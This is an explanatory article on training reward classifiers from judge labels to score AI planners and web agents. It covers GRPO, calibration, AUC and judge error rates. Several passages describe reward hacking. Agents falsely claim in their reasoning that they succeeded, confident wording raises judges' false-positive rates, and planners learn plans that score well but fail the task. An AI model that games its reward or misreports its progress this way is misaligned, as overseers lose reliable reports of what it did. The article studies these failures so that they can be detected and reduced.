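# Reward Models Trained on Judge Labels as Critics for AI Planners, and How Planners Exploit Them

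## What a planner, a judge and a reward classifier do

An AI planner is a model that writes a plan or chooses a sequence of actions for a task, which a program or a second model then carries out. For many tasks, no simple program can check the result, so developers have a person or a large language model judge whether each attempt succeeded. These judgments cost money and take time, so developers can collect several thousand of them, train a smaller model to predict them, and use its output to choose between plans or to train the planner. The smaller model is a *reward model*, the general term for a model that gives an attempt at a task a score for a training algorithm to raise. A known weakness of this method is that a planner trained to raise the score may find plans that score higher but still fail at the task.

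### One purchase, from proposal to update

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to operate live websites by clicking and typing, and tested it partly on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks in which a product has to meet several conditions. Suppose a customer asks such an agent to buy a waterproof jacket in size M for under $120, with delivery by Friday.

The *planner*, the model under training, proposes a plan, such as searching a particular shop, filtering by size and price, opening the best-rated jacket, checking the delivery date and ordering it. The *executor* is the model or program that carries out the plan. Developers often keep the executor fixed so that any improvement must come from better plans. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics and code, and *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) passes written plans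 from a trainable "global planner" to a separate agent that acts on them. Yang and colleagues use one model for both jobs. In all these cases, papers call the model under training the *policy*, treating it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output. *Plan* can mean a written plan, a reasoning trace, or the full record of actions, which papers call a trajectory or rollout.

After the executor finishes, the *judge* receives the request, the record of actions and some screenshots, and returns yes or no. This verdict is the *judge label*. In Yang and colleagues' main runs, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If the shop had no M left and the agent ordered an L, the right verdict is no, but the judge may well return yes if its screenshots don't show the size.

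The *gold label* is the best available answer to whether the attempt succeeded. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes its gold labels from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, each with a hand-written test, such as a check on one element of a page. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) instead uses the verdicts of six human experts and treats a model's verdict as an estimate of theirs. For the jacket, the shop's order database would show whether the attempt succeeded, but an outside developer cannot read it.

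The *reward classifier* learns from many judge labels. Given a new record, it returns a *score* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the attempt succeeded. (Strictly, it estimates the probability that the judge would return yes.)

The score then feeds *reinforcement learning*: the policy makes attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. Yang and colleagues use a version of GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which samples $G$ attempts at the same task and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

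$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose four attempts at the jacket score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.27, so the four *advantages* $A_i$ are roughly 1.5, 0.4, −0.7 and −1.1. The update makes the text and actions of the two higher-scoring attempts more probable and those of the other two less probable.

After enough updates, the planner no longer shops the way it did when the judge labelled its attempts. Yang and colleagues measured such a change in their own agent. Over 80 rounds of training, its average attempt shrank from 14.0 steps to 8.9, while the share of steps in which it diagnosed an obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. The growing difference between the plans the classifier was trained on and those the planner now produces is called *distribution shift*. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue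 in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation drives a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where surface marks of quality dominate the score. Raising the score without achieving the intended goal is called *reward hacking*.

### Why train a classifier when a judge exists

The most obvious reason to train a model on a judge's labels is cost. A typical training run by Yang and colleagues makes 43,200 judge calls, which cost about $545. That expense recurs with every rerun and variant, and human judges would cost far more. Yang and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 held-out attempts. An agent trained on its verdicts succeeded on 68.3% of benchmark tasks on average, compared with 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1. This model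 writes a rationale with each verdict, so it is a small judge rather than strictly a classifier.

A dedicated classifier is also faster than a language model that writes a rationale. The language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token needs another pass through the network. A reward model scores the whole record in a single pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring therefore takes considerably less computation than generating text.

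A classifier also gives graded scores. If all the attempts in a group fail, a yes-or-no judge gives them the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from that group. Yang and colleagues discard such groups. A classifier might give 0.35 to the attempt that found the right jacket with a Saturday delivery and 0.02 to the one that never left the home page, and the planner can learn from that difference. A score of 0.35 means that the attempt resembles others that passed about a third of the time. It doesn't measure how much of the task was completed, because no judge ever ranked one failure above another.

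Prompting a small model to act as judge would be cheaper than using a large one and would require no training, but the evidence that it works is poor. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) had a model make five attempts at each of a range of agent tasks, including shopping, and used different scorers to pick one attempt. The average score was 52.7 with no selection, 52.1 with an 8-billion-parameter model prompted as judge, and 61.5 with their best trained reward model. Their training data came from the environments' own rewards, which are cleaner than judge labels, so a classifier trained on judge labels may gain less.

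What the developer loses is a step of contact with the goal. The judge approximates the goal and the classifier approximates the judge. Wang and colleagues describe training on AI feedback in just these terms, as optimising a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values. Write $r^*$ for true success, $J$ for the judge label and $s$ for the score, and the error splits in two:

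$$r^* - s = (r^* - J) + (J - s)$$

The 89.8% above is a rate of agreement with the judge, which measures only the second bracket. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of attempts and a classifier, with its scores converted to yes or no, agrees with the judge on 90%. The classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 75%, if the judge was right every time they disagreed, to 95%, if the judge was wrong every time. If the classifier's disagreements are independent of the judge's errors, its accuracy is 78%.

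### The two meanings of "critic"

A reward model that scores finished attempts is a critic in the everyday sense, and this is the sense in which a reward classifier is a critic for a planner. Reinforcement learning has long used the word for something else. In actor–critic methods the actor is the policy, and the critic is a *value function*, which predicts how much reward the policy will collect from now on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it through the return $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

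$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

Halfway through the jacket purchase, with the filters set and a product page open, a value function might return 0.7, an estimate that this policy will complete the order from that point seven times in ten. The reward classifier gives a score only once the record is finished.

Some systems contain both a reward classifier and a critic. The web agent in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has an outcome reward model that labels the completed attempt YES or NO, and a critic with a "value head", an added output layer that returns a number. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training robots, pairs a success classifier with a critic that predicts future reward. The terminology can mislead even in careful papers. Yang and colleagues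 call GRPO "critic-free", and it has no value function, but everything their agent learns about success comes from a judge.

Errors in a value function and errors in a reward have different effects. Some algorithms subtract the value function's prediction from the reward as a baseline to reduce noise. If the baseline depends only on the situation, it doesn't change the expected update, so a bad one mostly wastes data. Other algorithms, including SERL's, train the policy directly on the value function's predictions, so a bad value function can mislead the policy. In both cases the value function learns from the reward, so the reward defines what training aims at. If the reward is wrong, even a perfect value function predicts the wrong thing.

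Planning papers mix the two for an understandable reason. If the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end and nothing is discounted, the value of a situation equals the probability of eventual success:

$$V(s_t) = P(\text{success} \mid s_t)$$

That is a number between 0 and 1, and a developer can fit it using the same labels and the same kind of network as a reward classifier. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests a classification loss as one way to train its value model. Conversely, Xia and colleagues' "reward model" learns to predict the expected future reward from each state, which is the textbook definition of a value function. The reward model in *RLAnything* (2026) rates both an action and its future influence.

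The distinction between a reward classifier and a value function is even less clear when the classifier scores a written plan before anyone has carried it out, because the score is then a forecast that depends on the executor. Keeping the executor fixed at least keeps the target of the forecast fixed. The correct output of a value function changes whenever the policy improves, whereas later training does not change whether a particular jacket order met the customer's conditions.

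### Where success models came from

Robotics researchers faced this problem early because a robot that learns from camera images has no simple way to tell whether it has finished its task. Luo and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to train a binary classifier on images of success and failure and use the logarithm of its predicted probability of success as the reward, $r(s) = \log p(e \mid s)$, where $s$ is the observed state and $e$ is the event of success. A state that the classifier rates at 0.9 gets a reward of about −0.1, and one rated at 0.01 gets −4.6. It was already known that the robot might discover states that fool the classifier. VICE, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, addresses this by adding the states the robot visits to the training set as negatives and updating the classifier after each iteration.

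With language models, labels often record a preference instead of success, because people find it easier to say which of two summaries or pieces of advice they prefer than whether one "succeeded". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates the use of such models in language-model training to around 2022.

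Work on mathematics returned to yes-or-no labels. A program can compare a final answer with the reference, so gold labels are easy to produce. Early *verifiers* were classifiers that scored whole solutions to rank or filter them, and later work labelled individual steps. Liu and colleagues point out that a step label can mean either that the step is correct or that it is likely to lead to a correct answer. This is the same ambiguity as in "critic", applied to single steps.

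The first success models for web agents were prompted rather than trained. Pan and colleagues had vision and language models judge attempts on websites and phones. In their better set-ups, the judges agreed with gold labels 74.4% to 92.9% of the time, and using the verdicts improved a WebArena agent's success rate by up to 29% in relative terms. In the same year, Qi and colleagues published WebRL, which trained a dedicated outcome reward model. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) presents it as a response to the scarcity of feedback on the web. Fewer pipelines have followed WebRL's approach than one might expect. Of the nine earlier web-agent training pipelines that Yang and colleagues list as using some reward or judge, four use rules, three use a prompted judge, one uses a mixture, and only WebRL uses a trained judge alone. Software is closer to mathematics because unit tests can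 check a program, and Han and colleagues use executable tests for their code tasks.

### Yes-or-no labels and pairwise preferences

Both kinds of label survive, and they lead to different models. With a yes-or-no label $y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) and a score $s$, the usual training objective is *binary cross-entropy*, which Liu and colleagues give in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right]$$

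For a successful attempt, a score of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.3. With a preference between two attempts $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ at the same task $p$, the usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry* objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(p,\tau^+) - R(p,\tau^-)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $R$ is an unbounded number, and the loss depends only on the difference between ratings, so ratings of 2 and 0 give the same loss as ratings of 12 and 10. A model trained this way can rank four attempts at the jacket, but its training sets no threshold for success, so the developer cannot tell from the ratings that all four failed.

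Developers can turn yes-or-no labels into pairs by matching successes with failures on the same task. Eight attempts with three successes yield fifteen pairs. Eight failures yield none, so the pairwise model never learns from the planner's hardest tasks. Despite this drawback, *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites a comparison in which the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss produced the best outcome reward model. Comparing attempts at one task also removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses this to test reward models. It holds the request and the environment fixed, varies only the agent's attempt, and counts how often the model's choice matches the gold label. Because this test checks only which attempt the model ranks higher, a model can pass it and still give useless probabilities.

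Whether a judge should label a single attempt or compare two depends mostly on the task. If the task is to order a size M jacket under $120 by Friday, the judge can tell from one attempt whether the conditions were met. A request for "a nice jacket" has no such conditions to check, so comparing two candidates probably gives a more reliable label.

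## Collecting labels from a judge

A judge can accept a plan that failed or reject one that succeeded. The *false-positive rate* is the share of failed plans the judge accepts, and *recall* is the share of successful plans it accepts. Papers more often report *precision*, the share of accepted plans that succeeded, and sometimes *negative predictive value*, the share of rejected plans that failed. When the labels will train a planner, accepting failures is usually the worse error because the planner learns to repeat the failed plans, while rejecting successes mostly wastes good examples.

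### What to label

A judge usually labels the whole episode, giving one yes or no for the full record of actions. The developer still has to decide what that label measures. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates an *outcome* label, which records whether the user got what they asked for, from a *process* label, which records how well the agent acted given what the site allowed. Suppose the agent finds the right jacket in size M, but the shop then demands a login that the agent doesn't have. The agent gets full credit on the process label and fails on the outcome label. A classifier that estimates the probability of success needs outcome labels, but process labels are also worth keeping because they show which failures came from the planner and which from the site.

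A judge can also label single steps. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a judge read the whole record and sort the actions into two groups, correct ones and wrong or redundant ones. Agents trained on these labels succeeded on 32.2% of tasks in five desktop programs, compared with 21.8% for each of two earlier methods that used the same judge's verdicts on whole episodes. The earlier methods also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much the step labels contributed. Step labels are harder to get right. If the agent picks a jacket with Saturday delivery at step 4 and could still have gone back at step 9, it isn't obvious which step was wrong.

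Subgoals are a compromise, since a judge can see whether one like "the cart holds a size M jacket" has been met. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check subgoals.

To label a written plan, the developer can run it through the executor, have the judge label the result, and attach that label to the plan. The same plan may succeed on one run and fail on another, so several runs per plan give a better label than a single run.

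### What the judge sees

A judge given only the last screenshot has less to process, but a page confirming an order may not show the size. Sun, Liu and colleagues compared judges given only the last screenshot with judges given all of them. With all the screenshots, GPT-4o's precision rose from 68.1% to 72.1% on the web tasks of *AgentRewardBench*, and from 46.3% to 74.6% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The precision of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 64.5% to 26.2% on the web tasks. They suggest that its training included too few long sequences of screenshots. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on about 860 of GPT-4o's evaluations. With all the screenshots, it reached a precision of 71.6% and a negative predictive value of 91.2% on the web tasks. On OSWorld, the figures were 73.9% and 90.5%.

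Another solution is to select the evidence. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a judge called WebJudge that works in three steps:

1. It lists the key requirements of the task.
2. It rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It decides between success and failure from the requirements, the selected screenshots and the log of actions.

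It ignores the agent's final answer, because agents often claim things there that never happened. Xue and colleagues tested three versions on the 1,302 attempts in AgentRewardBench. The table compares them with other judges. The last column is the average difference between the success rates measured by the judge and by human experts.

| Judge | Evidence | Precision | Gap to human success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
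| GPT-4o, prompted by *AgentRewardBench* | actions, reasoning, text of the last page | 69.8% | 8.1 points |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues' trained judge | actions, all screenshots | 71.6% | not reported |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | actions, selected screenshots | 73.7% | 5.9 points |
| WebJudge-7B (a small model selects the screenshots) | actions, selected screenshots | 75.7% | 6.0 points |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | actions, selected screenshots | 82.0% | 10.5 points |
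| The benchmarks' own rules | a hand-written test per task | 83.8% | 9.8 points |

The most precise version of WebJudge has the largest gap because it is strict. Experts found that an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 55.1% of WebArena tasks, while WebJudge with o4-mini counted only 33.3% as successes. A small gap can make a judge look more accurate than it is, because accepted failures and rejected successes cancel out in the total.

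### Whether the judge should read the planner's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action. Showing this reasoning to the judge can help explain what the agent was doing, but the judge may accept false claims in it. In one case from AgentRewardBench, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as successful.

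*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how an agent's stated reasoning affects a judge's verdict. The study rewrote the reasoning in 800 attempts at web tasks, left every action and screenshot unchanged, and compared the verdicts of nine models before and after. Reasoning that claimed progress the agent hadn't made raised the false-positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. A more confident tone, with no new claims, raised it by 5 to 10 points. In one example, the agent clicked on 31 March when the task called for 30 March. After the reasoning was rewritten to say that the site had confirmed the correct date, the judge changed its verdict to success.

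The remedies helped only partly. Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the reasoning prevents this kind of deception, but it lowered recall, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. The study attributes this drop to judges' difficulty interpreting bare actions, such as a click at some position on the page.

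For labels that will become a reward, hiding the reasoning from the judge still looks like the better choice. The lower recall loses some examples, but a judge that relies on the reasoning lets the planner earn reward without doing the task. Logging actions in plain words ("clicked the size M button") might recover some of the recall, although *Gaming the Judge* didn't test this. Accuracy aside, training that rewards persuasive reasoning can make the reasoning less honest, and so less useful to people who read it to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) discusses graders that do not see this reasoning, known as the chain of thought.

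### The wording of the question

If the prompt is only "Did the agent succeed?", the judge has to decide what counts as success. In AgentRewardBench, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. A list of criteria makes this mistake less likely. For the jacket, the judge would have to confirm that the agent met each of the customer's conditions and placed the order. The prompt should also settle predictable questions, such as whether the $120 includes shipping.

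In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) gave each task such a list and counted an attempt as a success only if it met every criterion. They checked the judges against human verdicts on 80 attempts. The list raised precision for all three judge models, but it lowered GPT-4o's recall because some criteria were too strict. They accept the lower recall to get cleaner rewards.

Rosset and colleagues found that models writing these lists often add requirements that the user never stated. For the jacket, a model might add "the best-rated jacket", which was in the agent's plan but not in the request. Rosset and colleagues recommend writing the criteria from the task alone, because a model that has already seen the attempt tends to write criteria that fit that attempt.

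The finished judge selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately and makes an extra pass to check for things the user didn't ask for, such as a warranty in the cart. On 106 attempts labeled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. WebJudge, using the same underlying model, accepted 26% of failures and rejected 29% of successes, so the new design reduced false positives with little loss of recall. The new judge accepted only 1% of failures on another 140 attempts, but its designer had tuned it on those attempts, so 8% is the fairer figure.

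People can disagree about what counts as success even when the wording is precise. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled as successes, and judged 8 of them to be failures. A judge's measured precision therefore depends on the guidelines used to produce the gold labels.

### One judge or several

Asking the same judge several times helps only if its verdict changes from one run to the next. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with GPT-4o three times on six agents, and the standard deviation of each agent's measured success rate averaged 1.1 percentage points. With 300 tasks per agent, this implies that roughly 7% of verdicts changed between two runs, if verdicts vary independently. The judge disagreed with people on about 16% of verdicts, so most of its errors would remain if it were asked again.

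Using different models ought to help more. If three judges each accept 15% of failures and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts only 6%:

$$3(0.15)^2(0.85) + (0.15)^3 \approx 0.061$$

If all three judges accept the same failures, the vote still accepts 15%. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that real judges are closer to this case. It tested 27 models on 1,019 attempts at web, phone and desktop tasks, and found that they shared a tendency to accept failed attempts in which the agent declared success. On 284 hard cases, mostly ones on which human annotators had disagreed, the best model scored below 70% and the average was 52%, barely better than chance. Adding a second judge from another company may therefore help less than adding one that sees different evidence.

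### How many labels people check

Human checks of judge labels are usually small. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for agents that operate graphical interfaces, had people review 100 attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 87, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2% for the agreement rate.

A sample of 100 attempts can be enough to identify a very bad judge, but it gives only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. If 70 of the attempts had failed and the judge had accepted 15% of those, the estimate would be based on ten or eleven cases, and its 95% interval would run from about 8% to 25%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either way would take around 540 failed attempts. Careful labeling also takes a lot of time. Sun, Cheng and colleagues used three annotators per attempt, with two senior reviewers for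 disagreements, and spent about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each attempt in the final set.

Human annotators also make mistakes. In AgentRewardBench, two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the attempts that both labelled. Rosset and colleagues asked annotators for a verdict, showed them the model judge's reasoning, and asked again. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure after the judge had identified an error they had missed. Some may simply have deferred to the judge, so it makes sense to record annotators' verdicts before showing them the judge's reasoning.

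Program checks can also be wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual review of OSWorld's test scripts. The scripts had accepted no failed attempts, but two annotators found 37 and 35 successes among the attempts the scripts had rejected, agreeing on 34. Sun, Liu and colleagues used rule-based checks as gold labels on OSWorld, so some of the "false positives" behind their 73.9% precision may have been real successes.

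### Estimating the true success rate

Suppose 30% of 1,000 plans truly succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 15% of failures. It accepts 270 of the 300 successful plans and 105 of the 700 failed ones. Of these 375 accepted plans (37.5% of the total), 72% truly succeed.

The raw acceptance rate therefore overstates the planner's success rate by 7.5 points. To correct it, write $q$ for the true success rate, $t$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $a$ for the acceptance rate. Accepted plans are either successes or failures, so

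$$a = qt + (1-q)f$$

and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{a-f}{t-f} = \frac{0.375-0.15}{0.90-0.15} = 0.30$$

The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the audit. If the false-positive rate measured in the audit had been 10%, the formula would have returned 34%, and at 20% it would have returned 25%.

The formula uses only the total, so it can correct the total but not the individual labels. It implies that 105 of the accepted plans failed and 30 of the rejected plans succeeded, but not which ones. A classifier trained on these labels is still trained on 105 failures marked as successes.

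The same arithmetic shows why a precision figure from one benchmark may not hold for another planner. If only 10% of plans succeed, the same judge accepts 90 successes and 135 failures out of 1,000 plans, and its precision drops from 72% to 40%. Its success labels are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest tasks, even if its error rates are no higher there.

### Random and systematic errors

How much the wrong labels matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose first that they don't, so that every failed plan has the same 15% chance of acceptance and every successful plan the same 90% chance. For a plan with features $x$, the probability that the judge accepts it is

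$$P(J=1 \mid x) = f + (t-f)\,P(r^*=1 \mid x)$$

This is what a classifier learns if it has enough data. It increases linearly with the true probability of success, so the classifier still ranks plans correctly, although its scores only range from 0.15 to 0.90. The correction above also works on the scores, turning 0.75 into 0.8 and 0.30 into 0.2. Random errors slow learning, but more labels make up for them.

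Now suppose the 105 accepted failures are all jackets in the wrong size. The judge accepts every wrong-size order because its screenshots don't show the size, and it rejects every other failure. The false-positive rate is still 15% and the formula still returns 30%, but every wrong-size order is now labelled a success. If the classifier can recognise these orders, perhaps from the action log, it will learn to score them near 1, above the 0.9 it gives a correct order. More labels from the same judge would only make the classifier more confident, and training the planner on the classifier's score would push it towards ordering the wrong size.

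Most of the evidence suggests that judge errors are largely systematic. Different models are lenient in the same way, their verdicts shift when an agent claims success, and most errors would recur if the judge were run again. *ANCHOR* is a partial exception because it describes most of its 13 disagreements as minor, borderline cases. Strict judges can make systematic errors too. If a judge rejects every order the agent placed by an unusual route, the classifier learns to predict that unusual routes fail.

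An overall agreement rate doesn't show how many errors are of each kind, so the auditor should count the two kinds separately and record the cause of each mistake. If most of the failures the judge accepted involve jackets in the wrong size, the developer can show the judge the screenshot in which the agent chose the size and have it relabel those attempts.

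## Training and testing the reward classifier

Each labelled attempt becomes a training example, with the request and the record of actions as the input and yes or no as the answer. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the training of a classifier on such examples for agents that fix reported software bugs. Its labels came from unit tests, which are small programs that check the repaired code, and not from a judge. Unit tests are sometimes wrong too, but an agent's claims of success don't affect their results, so a classifier trained on judge labels may well do worse.

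### From a record to a score

Shum and colleagues format every attempt the same way. The text contains the agent's instructions, each action and the response to it, and the final patch (the proposed change to the code). It ends with the question of whether the agent resolved the user's request, which the classifier answers with a single token, YES or NO. In the jacket example, the order confirmation would replace the patch.

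The classifier is an ordinary language model, so it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The score uses only two of them:

$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the token's probability $p$. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

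Training minimises the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. For a successful attempt that is $-\log p_{\text{yes}}$, and since $p_{\text{yes}} = s\,(p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}})$,

$$-\log p_{\text{yes}} = -\log s \;-\; \log(p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}})$$

The first term is the binary cross-entropy for a success. The second shrinks to zero as the model stops giving probability to other tokens. For a failure, $1-s$ replaces $s$.

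Suppose the classifier gives the same score $s$ to a group of attempts that look alike to it, and a share $p$ of them are labelled yes. Their average cross-entropy is $-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)$, which is smallest at $s=p$. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the score towards the frequency of yes labels among such attempts in the training data, even if that frequency is different for the planner that the classifier will later score.

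Long records can exceed the classifier's token limit. Most earlier classifiers for software agents had a limit of 32,000 tokens, but only 12.5% of the attempts in Shum and colleagues' test were that short, while 99.5% fit within 128,000 tokens. When they chose the highest-scored of 32 attempts at each task, raising the limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the success rate from 67.4% to 74.4%, partly because long, correct solutions could then be scored.

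The classifier's input should also include no more of the agent's commentary than the judge's prompt did. If the input includes the agent's reasoning but the prompt left it out, the classifier can learn that confident agents tend to pass, and the planner can then raise its score by sounding confident.

### Splitting the data by task

The developer tests the classifier on labelled attempts kept out of training, and should hold out all the attempts at a task together. Suppose a planner succeeds on 90% of its attempts at half of the tasks and on 10% at the other half. If attempts at the same task appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can memorise which tasks are easy and be right about 90% of the test attempts without using anything the agent did. It would not help choose between four attempts at the jacket task.

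In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) choose 20% of their software issues at random and move every attempt at those issues into the test set, so that no issue appears in both training and testing. Shum and colleagues go further and test on a separate benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks.

In a second split, by planner, Shum and colleagues tested the classifier on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, which had supplied none of the training data. Their final classifier did somewhat worse on these attempts, with an AUC of 0.748, than on attempts by the two planners that had supplied training data, where its AUCs were 0.783 and 0.768.

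### AUC and calibration error

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration error measures how far the scores are from observed success rates. The table gives invented scores from three classifiers for six attempts at one task.

| Attempt | Result | Classifier P | Classifier Q | Classifier R |
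|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 | success | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | success | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 4 | failure | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 5 | failure | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 6 | failure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| **AUC** | | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| **Calibration error** | | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Three successes and three failures make nine pairs of one success and one failure. Classifier P ranks the success above the failure in every pair except attempts 3 and 4, so its AUC is 8/9. Classifier Q ranks five of the nine pairs correctly.

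To compute the calibration error, the developer sorts the attempts into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share that succeeded:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Big|\,\text{success rate in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m\Big|$$

$B_m$ is a bin and $n$ is the number of attempts. Shum and colleagues use ten bins, but two are enough here, one below 0.5 and one above. Classifier P scores four attempts above 0.5. Their average score is 0.75 and three of the four succeeded, so that bin has no error. The other two attempts average 0.15 and both failed, so that bin's error is 0.15. The total is $\frac{4}{6}(0)+\frac{2}{6}(0.15)=0.05$.

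All three classifiers give attempt 1 the highest score, so selecting the top-scoring attempt with any of them would yield a success. But as a reward under GRPO, Q would make the failed attempts 4 and 5 more likely, because they score above the group's average, and the successful attempts 2 and 3 less likely, because they score below it. R's scores are exactly half of P's, and GRPO cancels out the halving when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so R has the same effect on training as P. R's calibration error matters only if the developer sets a threshold for success or adds the score to another reward.

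Good calibration isn't enough either. If half of all attempts succeed, a classifier that scores every attempt 0.5 has no calibration error, but the planner learns nothing from it. This is a counterexample to the argument Shum and colleagues make in an appendix, that a calibrated score leads, on average, to the same update as the true result.

AUC also has a weakness when it pools attempts from different tasks. The classifier that memorised the easy tasks has a pooled AUC of 0.90 but an AUC of 0.5 within any single task. Shum and colleagues compute AUC over all 16,000 test attempts together, so a classifier can raise its score by recognising easy tasks as well as good attempts. The average AUC within tasks is more relevant for GRPO, which only compares attempts at the same task.

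### How much data, and in what mix

Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts, of which about 100,000 were usable, and trained classifiers on samples of different sizes. They had each classifier pick the best of $k$ attempts. Success generally kept rising with $k$ when the classifier had more than 20,000 training examples, but it could fall with fewer than 5,000, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a failure that the classifier wrongly scores very high. Increasing the training set from 25,000 examples to 100,000 improved the picks only slightly but helped the classifier separate successes from failures more clearly. Calibration improved most, and the error with 500 examples was 0.481, about seven times the error with 100,000.

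A few thousand judge labels is therefore within the range where these classifiers were unreliable. Shorter and more uniform tasks may need fewer examples, but a best-of-$k$ curve that turns downwards is a clear sign that the classifier was trained on too few.

They also varied the ratio of successes to failures while holding the amount of data fixed. The table shows results on attempts by two planners, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, which succeed on 51.6% and 67.0% of tasks in one try.

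| Successes : failures | AUC (Flash / Max) | Calibration error (Flash / Max) | Success, best of 32 (Flash / Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 / 0.755 | 0.080 / 0.121 | 62.0% / 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 / 0.734 | 0.132 / 0.157 | 60.8% / 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 / 0.736 | 0.235 / 0.371 | 61.0% / 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 / 0.742 | 0.185 / 0.299 | 61.6% / 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 / 0.738 | 0.349 / 0.541 | 60.2% / 70.6% |

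The ratio hardly affects ranking but has a large effect on calibration. Most of that effect probably comes from the loss. In a 1:8 training set only 11% of attempts succeed, so the classifier learns to give low scores, and it then meets planners that succeed more than half the time. If so, the developer can correct the scores without retraining. Write $\pi_0$ for the success rate in the training set and $\pi$ for the planner's, and adjust the odds:

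$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

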